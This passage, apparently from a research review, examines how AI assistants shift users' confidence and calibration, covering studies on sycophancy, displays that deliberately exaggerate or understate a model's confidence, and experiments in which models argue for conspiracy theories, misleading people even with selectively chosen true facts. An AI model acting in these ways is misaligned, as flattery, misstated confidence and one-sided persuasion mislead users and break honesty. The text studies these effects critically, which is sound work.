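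Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how convinced people were that they were in the right. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. When they imagined themselves as the narrator, people who saw the endorsement rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who saw the other response. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat, and the corresponding difference was 1.04 points.

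Both experiments compared a sycophantic AI with another AI, so the difference could mean that the sycophantic one strengthened people's conviction, that the other weakened it, or some of each. The scale also measures how far in the right people felt rather than how sure they were, and someone can be certain that both sides were equally to blame. So these ratings can't go into a scoring rule, even in the first experiment, where the Reddit verdicts provide a sort of answer key.

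The results still matter for calibration because participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. If people enjoy unwarranted agreement, they are unlikely to notice its effect on their judgment.

### Evidence on the other side

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. They found that AI advice moved choices away from people's initial leanings on average, in both moral and non-moral decisions. They also asked experts to predict how the advice would affect people's choices, and the vast majority were wrong.

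The AI was sycophantic, about as much as other leading models. It flattered users and gave more reasons for what they were already inclined to do. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, users moved less from their initial leanings, but the useful information in the advice generally outweighed the effect of sycophancy.

This is good evidence that chat assistants don't simply entrench what people already think. It is weaker evidence about overconfidence, because the main result concerns people's choices rather than their confidence in them. Someone who planned to put 80% of their savings into shares might move towards the middle, to 60%, after talking to an AI, but be much surer of the 60% than they were of the 80%.

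In a trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of people answering difficult factual questions outside their expertise. One group could use several leading language models, and the other could use only the internet. The people with language models were more confident at every stage. Both groups were badly overconfident, but the language-model users were better calibrated in the sense that their answers scored higher at the same stated confidence. When people said they were 100% sure, those with language models scored about 0.45 on average and those without scored about 0.35.

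This doesn't quite show that the language models reduced overconfidence, because overconfidence also depends on how often people claim to be sure. Here is an invented example that uses the real figures for 100% confidence:

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Right when 100% sure | 45% | 35% |
| Right when 20% sure | 10% | 5% |
| How often they say 100% | 50% of answers | 10% of answers |
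| Average overconfidence | 32.5 points | 20 points |

The language-model users are closer to perfect calibration at both levels of confidence, but they claim certainty five times as often and are more overconfident overall. Zhang and colleagues compare calibration curves and don't report a Brier score for this comparison. For questions with clear right and wrong answers, researchers could calculate one from the confidence ratings, and it would account for how often people used each level. The evidence also comes from few people, since ten participants did most of the shorter tasks.

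Forecasting would be a good way to test how conversations affect calibration. The assistant can't look up the answers because nobody knows them yet, and the forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known. In a trial reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an assistant as they worked. One assistant gave advice modelled on the methods of highly accurate forecasters. The researchers designed another to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. A control group had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice.

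Both assistants improved accuracy, by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. The deliberately overconfident assistant's result is surprising because Li and colleagues found that people gained less from an overconfident AI than from a calibrated one. One question had a large influence on the results. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one, which looks closer to what one would expect. But this analysis was exploratory, and with only six questions, the ranking of the two assistants could depend on which ones the researchers asked.

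These figures show that people can benefit from talking to an overconfident assistant, but not whether the forecasters became overconfident themselves. A trial could test that by using the before-and-after procedure on many yes/no events.

### What could reconcile the findings

**The accuracy of the assistant.** The ChatGPT users in Fernandes and colleagues' second study were less overconfident only because they gained more accuracy than confidence. If they had gained the same confidence but no accuracy, their overconfidence would have been about 37 points instead of 18. The ordinary GPT-5.1 in the number puzzle came close to this, raising users' confidence while leaving nearly everyone with the wrong rule.

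Results for one model may therefore not hold for its successors. If a better model solved 19 of the 20 law-school problems, and users copied its answers but still estimated their score at 17, they would look underconfident. On harder problems, users could look overconfident if they keep the trust they formed on easy ones.

The studies differ in whether users gave the assistant an opinion to agree with. In the number puzzle, participants typed their guess into the chat before each new example. The people who talked about politics or their own quarrels also gave the assistant something to agree with. The law-school participants mostly didn't share a view. A button let them copy the question into the chat, and the researchers set aside about three quarters of the messages, mainly because they were copies of the questions.

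Stating a view doesn't always lead to entrenchment, as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows. The coin example suggests a reason. Suppose the coin favours tails, the user has said it favours heads, and the assistant mixes real tosses with invented ones that match the user's theory. If more than half of the tosses are invented, the user hears about more heads than tails and becomes certain of the wrong theory. If fewer than half are invented, the user still arrives at the truth, but more slowly, needing about twice as many tosses when a quarter are invented. A moderately sycophantic assistant could therefore correct people's beliefs on balance, while a strongly sycophantic one entrenched them. Real conversations are more complicated than coin tosses, and nobody has measured how sycophantic an assistant must be before it entrenches beliefs.

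In two-stage elicitation, letting the assistant see a participant's first judgment may cause sycophancy that wouldn't otherwise have occurred. Researchers should record that judgment privately, then randomly assign half of the participants to tell the assistant what they think. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any inflated confidence comes from the assistant's agreement.

Even within one experiment, the answer can depend on whether researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer or how many they got right in total. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people without AI were on average 75% sure of each answer, which implies about 15 right answers out of 20, but they estimated only 13.6. People with ChatGPT were 85% sure, which implies 17, and they estimated 17.1. AI users would therefore seem less overconfident than other people if researchers looked at single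 answers, but there would be no difference if they looked at total scores.

People can become more certain of a political opinion for good or bad reasons, and no score can distinguish the two. But political opinions usually rest on factual claims that can be checked. Someone who wants stronger gun laws, for example, may believe that shootings fell in places that adopted them. A study of political conversations could ask participants how probable several such claims are before and after the chat, alongside the usual questions about attitudes. If the agreeable chatbot made people surer of the false claims as well as the true ones, the change would be visible in their Brier scores.

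## Does the effect last once the AI is gone, and can it be corrected?

The second judgment in a before-and-after study shows how sure people are with the AI's help. A third judgment, on new questions without the AI, shows whether using it has changed how sure they are when they work alone.

Suppose a user working alone is right 65% of the time and 70% sure on average. With an AI, the same user is right 80% of the time and 80% sure, so their confidence matches their accuracy. If the user then loses access to the AI and their accuracy falls back to 65% while their confidence stays at 80%, they are overconfident by 15 points, up from 5 at the start. Researchers who stopped measuring before the AI was removed would conclude that it had eliminated the user's overconfidence.

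Accuracy can follow a similar pattern. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. They did better during practice than students without access, but worse on a later exam taken without ChatGPT, and they didn't recognise the decline.

The third round needs new questions because people may remember the AI's responses to the old ones. The study also needs a control group that answers all three rounds without an AI, since confidence may change with practice.

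### Confidence drifts toward the AI's

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people judge short profiles in three rounds of 40, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Each profile gave details such as a person's age, education and job. Participants predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and said how sure they were. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. On their own, participants were right 64% of the time.

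In the middle round, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's answer for that profile, so the AI could have affected these answers only through what participants had seen on earlier profiles.

The gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4% shrank in the middle round. It widened a little in the last round but stayed smaller than at the start. The AI's role made no significant difference, whether it advised people, worked as an equal partner or made the decision while they watched. People's accuracy didn't change significantly between rounds, so changes in skill didn't justify the changes in confidence.

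The 90 people whom the AI advised also rated their confidence in a final decision after seeing its answer. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's was 3.0 points for those decisions, compared with 7.9 for their own first answers in the same round. Because people came much closer to the AI's confidence when they could see it, a study can't use the second measurement in place of the third.

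The effect of the drift on someone's calibration depends on where they start:

| Person's confidence | Number of people in the middle round | Effect of moving toward the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above their accuracy, below the AI's confidence | 201 | Calibration worsens |
| Above both | 25 | Calibration improves |
| Below both | 44 | Calibration improves at first, but can worsen if they move too far |

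Most people were in the group that the drift harms. Within that group, after adjusting for accuracy, people whose confidence was closer to the AI's tended to have a larger expected calibration error (the correlation between the confidence gap and the error was −0.80). But this is nearly true by definition, because if two people are equally accurate, both overconfident and both less than 80% sure, the one closer to 80% must be more overconfident. The correlation also compares different people in the same round, so it doesn't show how much anyone's calibration changed.

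A larger problem is that nobody completed all three rounds without an AI. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so if practice alone made them more confident, that would also have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, but regression to the mean could explain that.

Half of the participants learned after each profile whether they had been right. This feedback weakened the drift. By the last round, the gap was still significantly smaller than in the first for participants without feedback, but no longer for those who received it.

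### A cautious AI as a teacher

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* provides a stronger test because it varied how certain an AI appeared while keeping its accuracy at 94%. Three hundred novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells were cancerous, in three phases:

1. **Training.** They judged 100 cells and learned the true answer after each one.
2. **Practice.** They judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each one, instead of the true answer.
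3. **Test.** They judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback. The main analysis used their first judgments of 120 new cells.

The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to each of three displays. One group saw the model's original probabilities. The model was trained on the combined judgments of skilled human annotators, so its probabilities were about as confident as a person's would be, which is too low for a model that is right 94% of the time. Another group saw the same probabilities after the researchers had made them more extreme to match the model's accuracy. More than 80% of the adjusted probabilities were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only "cancer" or "not cancer".

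| | AI's calibration error | People's calibration error, training | People's calibration error, test | α, training | α, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | About the same | 0.28 | About the same |
| Verdicts only | n/a | 0.067 | About the same | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Only the cautious display, which was badly calibrated for the model, reduced people's calibration error. It also greatly reduced their over-extremity, the tendency to give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. If we ignore any bias towards one answer, the change in α means that about 77% of the cells people called 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous, up from 65%. People were still overconfident, but by about half as much.

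The cautious display didn't clearly make the novices better at telling the cells apart. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, and the cautious group's 0.010 rise in resolution was not reliably larger than the changes in the other groups. Adding up the parts of the Brier score gives this group roughly 0.255 in training, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and roughly 0.22 in the test, which is somewhat better. About two thirds of that improvement came from calibration.

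The researchers used the recalibration test from the third section to find out whether people had become less certain about every cell or only about the hard ones. If people had learned which cells were hard, their recalibrated judgments should have spread out more in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw only verdicts.

People seem to have copied the AI's general level of caution without learning when caution was needed. In all three groups, the recalibrated test judgments were only a slight mean-preserving spread of the training judgments, with no obvious difference between groups. The AI's own recalibrated judgments were far more spread out. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the calibration error results, but the accuracy and resolution results agree with it.

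If people learned only to be less sure, telling them to move every answer some way towards 50% might have worked as well as the AI. The experiment had no group that was given this instruction, and no group that practised without an AI.

The well-calibrated display did no measurable harm, although Li and colleagues' results suggest that a very certain AI might make novices even more certain. Almost half of the novices' training answers were already at most 10% or at least 90%, which left little room for them to become more extreme. People who start out less sure could react differently.

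The researchers acknowledge that they studied one visual task, novices recruited online, and a single model at one level of accuracy. They also tested people in the same session, which took a median of 48 minutes, and Li and colleagues ran their three rounds in one sitting too. These experiments show that an AI's influence on confidence can outlast its presence by minutes, but not whether it lasts until the next day. Researchers could test this by inviting participants back a week later to judge new questions.

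### Should an AI misstate its confidence on purpose?

An earlier study, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), changed an AI's displayed confidence in the opposite direction and found that people made better decisions when the AI exaggerated its confidence.

Their participants answered questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. In the first round, people changed their response only about half of the time. The researchers fitted a model of when people respond to advice and by how much, then used it to find the way of displaying the AI's confidence that should lead to the best final answers. They could multiply the log-odds of the AI's answer by one number and add another, but could not change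 which answer it favoured. The added number sets a minimum confidence. If it is 1, for example, the displayed confidence is never below 73%.

The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to the original or the exaggerated display. According to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the exaggeration improved accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. Among British participants, the gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

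Exaggeration worked because the AI was better than its users and they were ignoring good advice. The AI was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%. The benefit was larger on tasks where the AI was more accurate. Exaggeration may not help with a weaker AI. In the city-recognition experiment from the section on AI advice, the AI was right 70% of the time, and people gained less from an overconfident AI than from a calibrated one.

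Vodrahalli and colleagues also report that the exaggerated display raised people's confidence in the correct answer. They measured this by averaging confidence, counting it as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. This is absolute error in another form, and it rewards inflated confidence. If 50% counts as zero confidence and 100% as one, someone who is right 75% of the time and goes from 70% to 90% sure doubles their average from 0.2 to 0.4, while their calibration error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0225. The gains in accuracy are good evidence that the exaggeration helped people decide, but the gains in confidence don't show that it improved their calibration.

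The study didn't test people after taking the AI away. If users' confidence drifts toward what the AI displays, exaggerating the AI's confidence could improve their decisions now but leave them more overconfident later. The blood-cell experiment suggests that a display designed for learning should understate the AI's confidence instead, so a single altered number can't both improve immediate decisions and help users learn.

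One objection is that shading the truth for users' own good is itself a way of influencing them. Someone who sees 80% when the evidence supports only 70% has been given a false number, and may use it in ways the designer never considered, such as deciding whether to get a second opinion. The designer also chooses whether to shade the number up or down, and a company could use the same technique to make people trust its product more.

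Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't ready for practical use. They also describe it as a nudge that could help people absorb what a probability means. This defence is reasonable if people systematically misread accurate numbers, because a distorted number could then give them a more accurate belief. But the researchers used one adjustment for everyone, so it would also distort the beliefs of people who already read the numbers correctly.

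*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects secretly misreporting the model's confidence. It recommends that designers keep the accurate probability available and openly label any version altered for teaching. This seems right, though nobody has tested whether the cautious display would teach people as well if they knew it understated the model's confidence.

### Learning to discount an AI's confidence

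Exaggeration may also stop working once users notice it. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, so their participants had little chance to notice. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested what happens when people can check an AI's confidence against its results.

The 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour an AI claimed had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half of the time in every group, but how its confidence related to its accuracy differed between groups.

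| AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, but the reversed scale was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

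Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the linear-in-log-odds curve. If the AI states a confidence of c, the person thinks it has a chance v of being right, where

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w ln(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. After each answer, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to their error. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong,

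- new b = b + rate × (g − v)
- new w = w + rate × (g − v) × ln(c/(1 − c))

People started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so when the AI said 90%, they gave it an 89% chance of being right. If that answer turns out to be wrong and the learning rate is 0.2 for both numbers, b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.30. The next time the AI says 90%, the person gives it only a 75% chance. The full model, which lets the rates differ between people and between right and wrong answers, matched 75% of participants' judgments.

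This is encouraging, but the task made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have used it to judge 97% of the answers correctly. People also got feedback within seconds and had nothing else to attend to. Users of a chat assistant often never learn whether an answer was right, and the assistant's confidence may be reliable on one subject and misleading on another. The experiment also doesn't show whether people's confidence in their own answers became better calibrated, because it measured how they interpreted the AI's confidence.

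### Training people's confidence in themselves

There is evidence that simply telling people the right answers and their scores does little to improve their own calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 1994 study by Baranski and Petrusic and a 2025 study by Martin and Mandel for the claim that neither outcome feedback nor proper scoring rules improve calibration. Its own results fit this claim. During training, all 300 participants saw the true answer after every cell and, after every 50 cells, the chance of a bonus that their Brier score would have earned. Two of the three groups were no better calibrated in the test than they had been in training.

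One reason may be that people can learn so little from a single outcome. If someone who was 80% sure turns out to be wrong, they can't tell whether they should have said 60% or were unlucky. Training that does work has usually combined expert instruction with feedback on each person's pattern of errors, which is expensive and requires many judgments.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three cheaper methods on 241 people, using the same kind of income predictions as Li and colleagues. No AI was involved. A control group received no help with calibration, and the others used one of these methods:

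- **Think the opposite.** Before stating their confidence, people named features of the profile that pointed to the other answer, and the most likely reason they could be wrong.
- **Betting.** People could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction.
- **Calibration feedback.** People first made 20 extra predictions. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a graph of their confidence against their accuracy, with a summary such as "you tend to be over-confident". They received no feedback during the main task.

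Thinking of the opposite and calibration feedback both reduced expected calibration error compared with the control group, but betting didn't reduce it significantly. The researchers suggest that the coins weren't motivating enough, since 10 of them were worth only five cents. The bets were also badly designed for improving calibration because, like absolute error, they rewarded going to the extreme. People won or lost exactly what they staked, so someone with a probability q of being right could expect to gain 2q − 1 coins for each coin staked. Anyone above 50% would do best by betting all 10, whether they were 55% or 95% sure.

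All three methods also made people more accurate, perhaps because they thought harder. The feedback group had also practised on 20 more profiles with answers. Overconfidence falls when accuracy rises and confidence stays the same, so the lower calibration error could reflect better predictions as well as better self-knowledge.

People were poor judges of whether they needed the training. The control group had the worst calibration, but rated its confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and think-the-opposite groups rated theirs. Thinking of the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods, so people might not keep doing it by choice.

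Ma and colleagues then tested calibration feedback with 117 people who received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who received the feedback rejected less of the AI's good advice and made more accurate final decisions, but they did not follow significantly less of its bad advice. They were more likely to side with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but led to more errors when its confidence was misleading. Training users to judge themselves better therefore works best when the AI's confidence indicates whether it is right.

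The gain in final accuracy may not have come from better use of the AI. The trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, more often than the AI, and the advice didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy.

*Designing Against Deskilling* tried to change how people use an assistant. In its experiment, 704 people practised arithmetic with fractions and then took a test alone. Most had a chat assistant during practice that gave hints by default and full answers only on request. After each problem, some of them received *metacognitive feedback*, a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice, and what to notice about their understanding. The message didn't specify how much help to ask for.

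This feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. In simple averages, people with the assistant requested the full answer to about one practice problem in nine with the feedback and one in six without it. They solved about 66% of the test problems with the feedback and 60% without it, while people who had practised without an assistant solved 65%. Offering more points for using less help made no clear difference to either result.

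These results cover only skill, so they can't show whether the feedback improved calibration, which also depends on how confident people were in their answers.

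## What does a worse calibration score prove about the AI's influence?

If a study randomly assigns people to an assistant or a control group, and the assistant group's Brier score gets worse relative to the control group's, the assistance probably caused the harm. The researcher has to look at changes in calibration error and resolution to identify the kind of harm. The examples in this table start with the user from the third section, who said 0.6 or 0.4, was right 60% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.24.

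| Pattern | Calibration error | Resolution | User now says | Right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Same or lower | Higher | 0.8 or 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Informed but inflated | Higher | Higher | 0.9 or 0.1 | 70% | 0.25 |
| Inflated only | Higher | Same | 0.9 or 0.1 | 60% | 0.33 |
| Misled | Higher | Lower | 0.9 or 0.1 | 50% | 0.41 |

Calibration error and resolution both rise when a user is "informed but inflated", but they also rise in two other cases. In the first, the user's accuracy rises to 80% but they still say 0.6 or 0.4, so they are now underconfident. In the second, an AI misleads the user so badly that they are right only 20% of the time, as in the third section. Signed overconfidence distinguishes the first case from "informed but inflated", and accuracy or AUC distinguishes the second.

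Whether a user is labeled "misled" also depends on which statements the test includes. A researcher who deliberately includes many statements that the assistant gets wrong will count more users as misled than the assistant would mislead in ordinary use.

### An effect is not an intention

An "inflated only" result can be an unintended side effect of fluent text rather than a sign of manipulation. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations raised users' trust, so an assistant that writes at length because users like detail could produce the same scores as one designed to make users feel certain. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs other evidence, such as the assistant's instructions or what its developers rewarded in training.

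A bad method of persuasion can also improve a user's score. Suppose a user is 60% sure of a true statement, and an assistant says that only a fool would doubt it. If the user goes up to 95%, their Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.0025. If the assistant does this for every true statement and ridicules every false one, the user's resolution rises too, and the table classifies them as informed. Their beliefs are more accurate, but they have learned no reasons for them, and the same pressure might have worked for a false statement.

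### Assigning the AI's side at random

Making the AI argue for a randomly chosen side can test whether persuasion depends on the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then talked to a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence in the theory again.

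In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, and the two changes did not differ significantly in size. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories across the experiments as false.

For someone who starts at 55% on a false theory and moves by the average amount, the Brier scores would be:

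| | Belief | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 55% | 0.30 |
| After arguments against the theory | 43% | 0.18 |
| After arguments for the theory | 69% | 0.47 |

Scores improved when the model argued against the theories, but people moved about as far in the wrong direction when it argued for them, so most of the improvement seems to have depended on which side the model took. A researcher who had studied only the arguments against the theories might have concluded that people recognise good evidence. The truth may still have had some advantage, because 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

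The fourth experiment used newer models. Belief rose by 23.2 points when Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory and fell by 17.1 when it argued against it. Grok 4 produced similar changes (20.9 and 18.5), while Gemini 3 Pro lowered belief more (25.3) than it raised it (16.1). GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points even among people it was supposed to convince. Random assignment therefore measures the effect of giving a model a goal, which may differ from the effect of arguments for that goal.

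The third experiment shows why it is worth scoring users' beliefs as well as fact-checking the AI. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points when the model was assigned to argue for them. The rise was 11.9 points in the second experiment, which used the same model without this requirement. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 5 points. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker might find little wrong with such a conversation, but the user's Brier score would still get worse.

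These experiments measure how far models can shift people's beliefs when told to persuade them, which ordinary assistants usually aren't told to do. The experiments had no group without persuasion, because earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. Each participant rated only one theory, with a starting rating between 25 and 75. So few of the theories on the list were true that people could score well by doubting everything.

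A study of calibration could use a balanced list of true and false statements and randomly assign the assistant to argue for a statement, argue against it, or only answer questions about it. If users' beliefs moved as far towards false claims as towards true ones, users would probably be following the assistant rather than the evidence. Researchers would have to correct the false beliefs afterwards. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

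### When there is no answer key

People often ask assistants about things that nobody can check yet, and a researcher can't calculate a Brier score for those questions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that needs only the probabilities. It rests on the idea that people who follow Bayes' rule can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. For example, if they expect tonight's reading to make them more confident of something, they should already be more confident of it now.

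Let p₀ be someone's probability before an update and p₁ their probability afterwards. The test compares two quantities:

- **Movement:** (p₁ − p₀)²
- **Fall in uncertainty:** p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)

The uncertainty p(1 − p) is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. It is also the Brier score that people expect to get when they honestly report p. Subtracting the movement from the fall in uncertainty gives

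p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁) − (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀ − p₁ − 2p₀² + 2p₀p₁ = (p₁ − p₀)(2p₀ − 1)

For a given starting belief, 2p₀ − 1 is fixed. Under Bayes' rule, the average of p₁ is p₀, so p₁ − p₀ averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This equality also holds over a series of updates, because the total difference is the sum of the differences from each update.

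We can call the difference *excess certainty*. (Augenblick and Rabin reverse its sign and call it excess movement.) When someone goes from 0.6 to 0.9, their uncertainty falls by 0.15 and the movement is 0.09, so the excess certainty is 0.06. A single result like this proves nothing, because someone who reasons perfectly well can produce it. Suppose they are at 0.6 and about to read evidence that will take them to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. Their excess certainty will be 0.06 in the first case and −0.06 in the second.

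A persistently positive average excess certainty is more informative. Excess certainty is positive whenever people move further towards the side they already favoured. If a hundred users start at 60% and end at an average of 75%, their average excess certainty is 0.03, and their beliefs have drifted in a direction they could have predicted.

### What a positive average can and cannot mean

Such a drift could have several causes. Suppose a user is 80% sure of an answer, with good reason, and consults an AI that is right 80% of the time. The AI will agree with the user 68% of the time. This table, adapted from an example by Augenblick and Rabin, shows how confident different users would be in their original answer afterwards.

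| User | If the AI agrees | If the AI disagrees | Average | Excess certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 94% | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| Gives the AI too little weight | 89% | 67% | 82% | +0.011 |
| Gives their earlier opinion too much weight | 98% | 80% | 93% | +0.075 |
| Gives the AI too much weight | 98% | 20% | 73% | −0.040 |

Users who give good advice too little weight also get a positive average, although those who ignore it completely get zero because their beliefs don't change. Kovach and colleagues found that people who were unsure of an answer tended to underweight AI advice, so a positive result might be due to users' stubbornness rather than to the assistant inflating their confidence.

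The test can also mislead if people begin underconfident. Suppose users are 60% sure of their answers but right 80% of the time, and then an AI shows them conclusive evidence. In 80% of cases they become certain they were right, and in the rest they become certain they were wrong. Their average confidence in their original answers rises from 60% to 80%, which gives an excess certainty of 0.04. The result looks like entrenchment, although every user now knows the truth. If users begin overconfident, learning the truth makes their average excess certainty negative.

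Kovach and colleagues' participants would probably have a negative average too. They moved towards 50% when the AI contradicted them and mostly stayed where they were when it agreed. A negative average would be consistent with overconfident first judgments and wouldn't prove whether the AI was a good influence.

The test can't detect some kinds of inflation. Excess certainty is always zero for updates that start at 50% and small for updates that start nearby. Someone who goes from 55% to 69%, like the average person whom the AI convinced in the conspiracy experiment, has an excess certainty of only 0.014.

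The test would also miss the inflation in Batista and Griffiths's mathematical model. In the model, individual users become certain but their average belief doesn't move, so the average excess certainty is zero even though their expected Brier score doubles. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge the general problem that people can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be mistaken about where their evidence comes from.

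Random noise with variance σ² in people's first judgments lowers the average excess certainty by 2σ². Noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would lower it by 0.02, which could hide a real drift.

Unchanged answers also pull the average towards zero. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the trials, people gave exactly the same estimate as before. It's unclear from the data whether they learned nothing or changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider. If two thirds of the answers in a calibration study didn't change and the rest had an average excess certainty of 0.06, the overall average would be only 0.02. Analysing only the changed answers would avoid this, but it wouldn't be a fair test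 because it would leave out the people who had reason to keep their answers.

A control group is useful here as well. Augenblick and Rabin analysed more than 3,000 people's forecasts of geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified, so a group without an AI may not average zero either. Subtracting the control group's average also removes the effect of noise in the first answers, which should be the same in both groups. It doesn't remove the effect of starting out underconfident, because that effect depends on how much people learn.

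The study also needs to record enough change in users' probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the squared changes, measured on a 0-to-1 scale, should add up to at least 3 before researchers rely on the usual statistical test. That takes about 34 changes of 30 percentage points each, or 300 changes of 10 points.

People must also give probabilities, because the arithmetic above doesn't apply to ratings of agreement like those Moore and colleagues collected. The language model in that study also always argued against the participant's initial side, so even with probabilities, successful persuasion would at first have pushed excess certainty below zero.

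### The same idea applied to language models

Researchers have used the test mainly on AI models' own reasoning. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, estimate how well a model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value is its present value, as with a Bayesian's beliefs.) They fit the line

p₁ − p₀ = a + M × p₀ + error

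The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero under Bayes' rule, and a positive value means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. If the starting beliefs average 50%, the average excess certainty is 2M times the variance of those beliefs, so it has the same sign as M.

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit debating forum and decisions about academic papers. Another language model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured each conclusion at different points. When the models reasoned step by step, the Martingale Score (M) was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions, so a starting opinion 10 points higher went with about one extra point of upward movement per step. On the forecasting questions, where the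 researchers could check the outcomes, higher values of M went with worse Brier scores.

The model that rated the reasoning could have affected these results. Human readers tend to find longer explanations more convincing, and if the rating model has the same bias, it could have given higher confidence ratings only because the text got longer. He and colleagues found that the model's ratings correlated well with those of two human evaluators, but the humans might have made the same mistake.

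*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in five newer models, which overreacted to new data when asked to choose chemistry and biology experiments and learn from the results. They overreacted especially after the first batch of results. The paper used both the Martingale Score and Augenblick and Rabin's test, and the overreaction remained after it corrected both for noise, which can make a rational reasoner appear to overreact.

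The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the models in He and colleagues' study mostly reasoned about information they already had, while those in Akke and colleagues' study received new measurements. Neither study measured users' beliefs, and He and colleagues leave applying their score to people and AI together for future work. A model that entrenches its own view might also make its users more certain, but we would have to measure the users' own judgments to find out.

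### When the belief changes the outcome

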